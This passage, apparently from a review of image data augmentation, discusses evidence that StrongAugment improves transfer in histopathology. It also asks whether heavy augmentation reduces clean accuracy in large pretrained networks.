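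One study compared StrongAugment with RandAugment, TrivialAugment and a version of RandAugment designed for stained tissue, using tests that included altered copies of the slides, slides from hospitals abroad and clinical cases. Networks trained with StrongAugment performed about equally well on all the tests, and their ROC AUC was up to 50 percentage points higher than that of networks trained with the other methods. At the largest gap, the weaker network did no better than guessing.

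Many of the altered copies use operations from StrongAugment's own list, and training on a distortion reliably helps with that distortion, so the slides from other hospitals and the clinical cases are better evidence of transfer. StrongAugment's success also fits the similarity account, since stains and scanners change colour and sharpness, and many operations on the list do too. The success is not evidence for binarisation in particular, because the version of TrivialAugment used for comparison could also posterise to 1 bit.

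### Large pretrained networks

Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized networks, and many trained them from scratch. A larger network could have the capacity to learn separate rules for transformed and unaltered images, which would protect clean accuracy but limit the benefit under a distribution shift. It could also learn more features that apply to both. Jang and colleagues trained two networks on faces and found more invariant units in the more elaborate Inception than in AlexNet.

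The best recent evidence comes from the 2026 challenge on detecting generated images, where Ant International's very large networks were trained with heavy distortions and still scored 0.997 on unaltered images. This suggests that heavy augmentation need not reduce a large pretrained network's performance on unaltered images much. But a small loss would be hard to detect in so high a score, and the same networks were not compared with versions trained without distortions. In object recognition, too, no experiment discussed here compares the clean accuracy of one large pretrained network trained with and without extreme transformations, so it remains open whether the trade-off persists at that scale.
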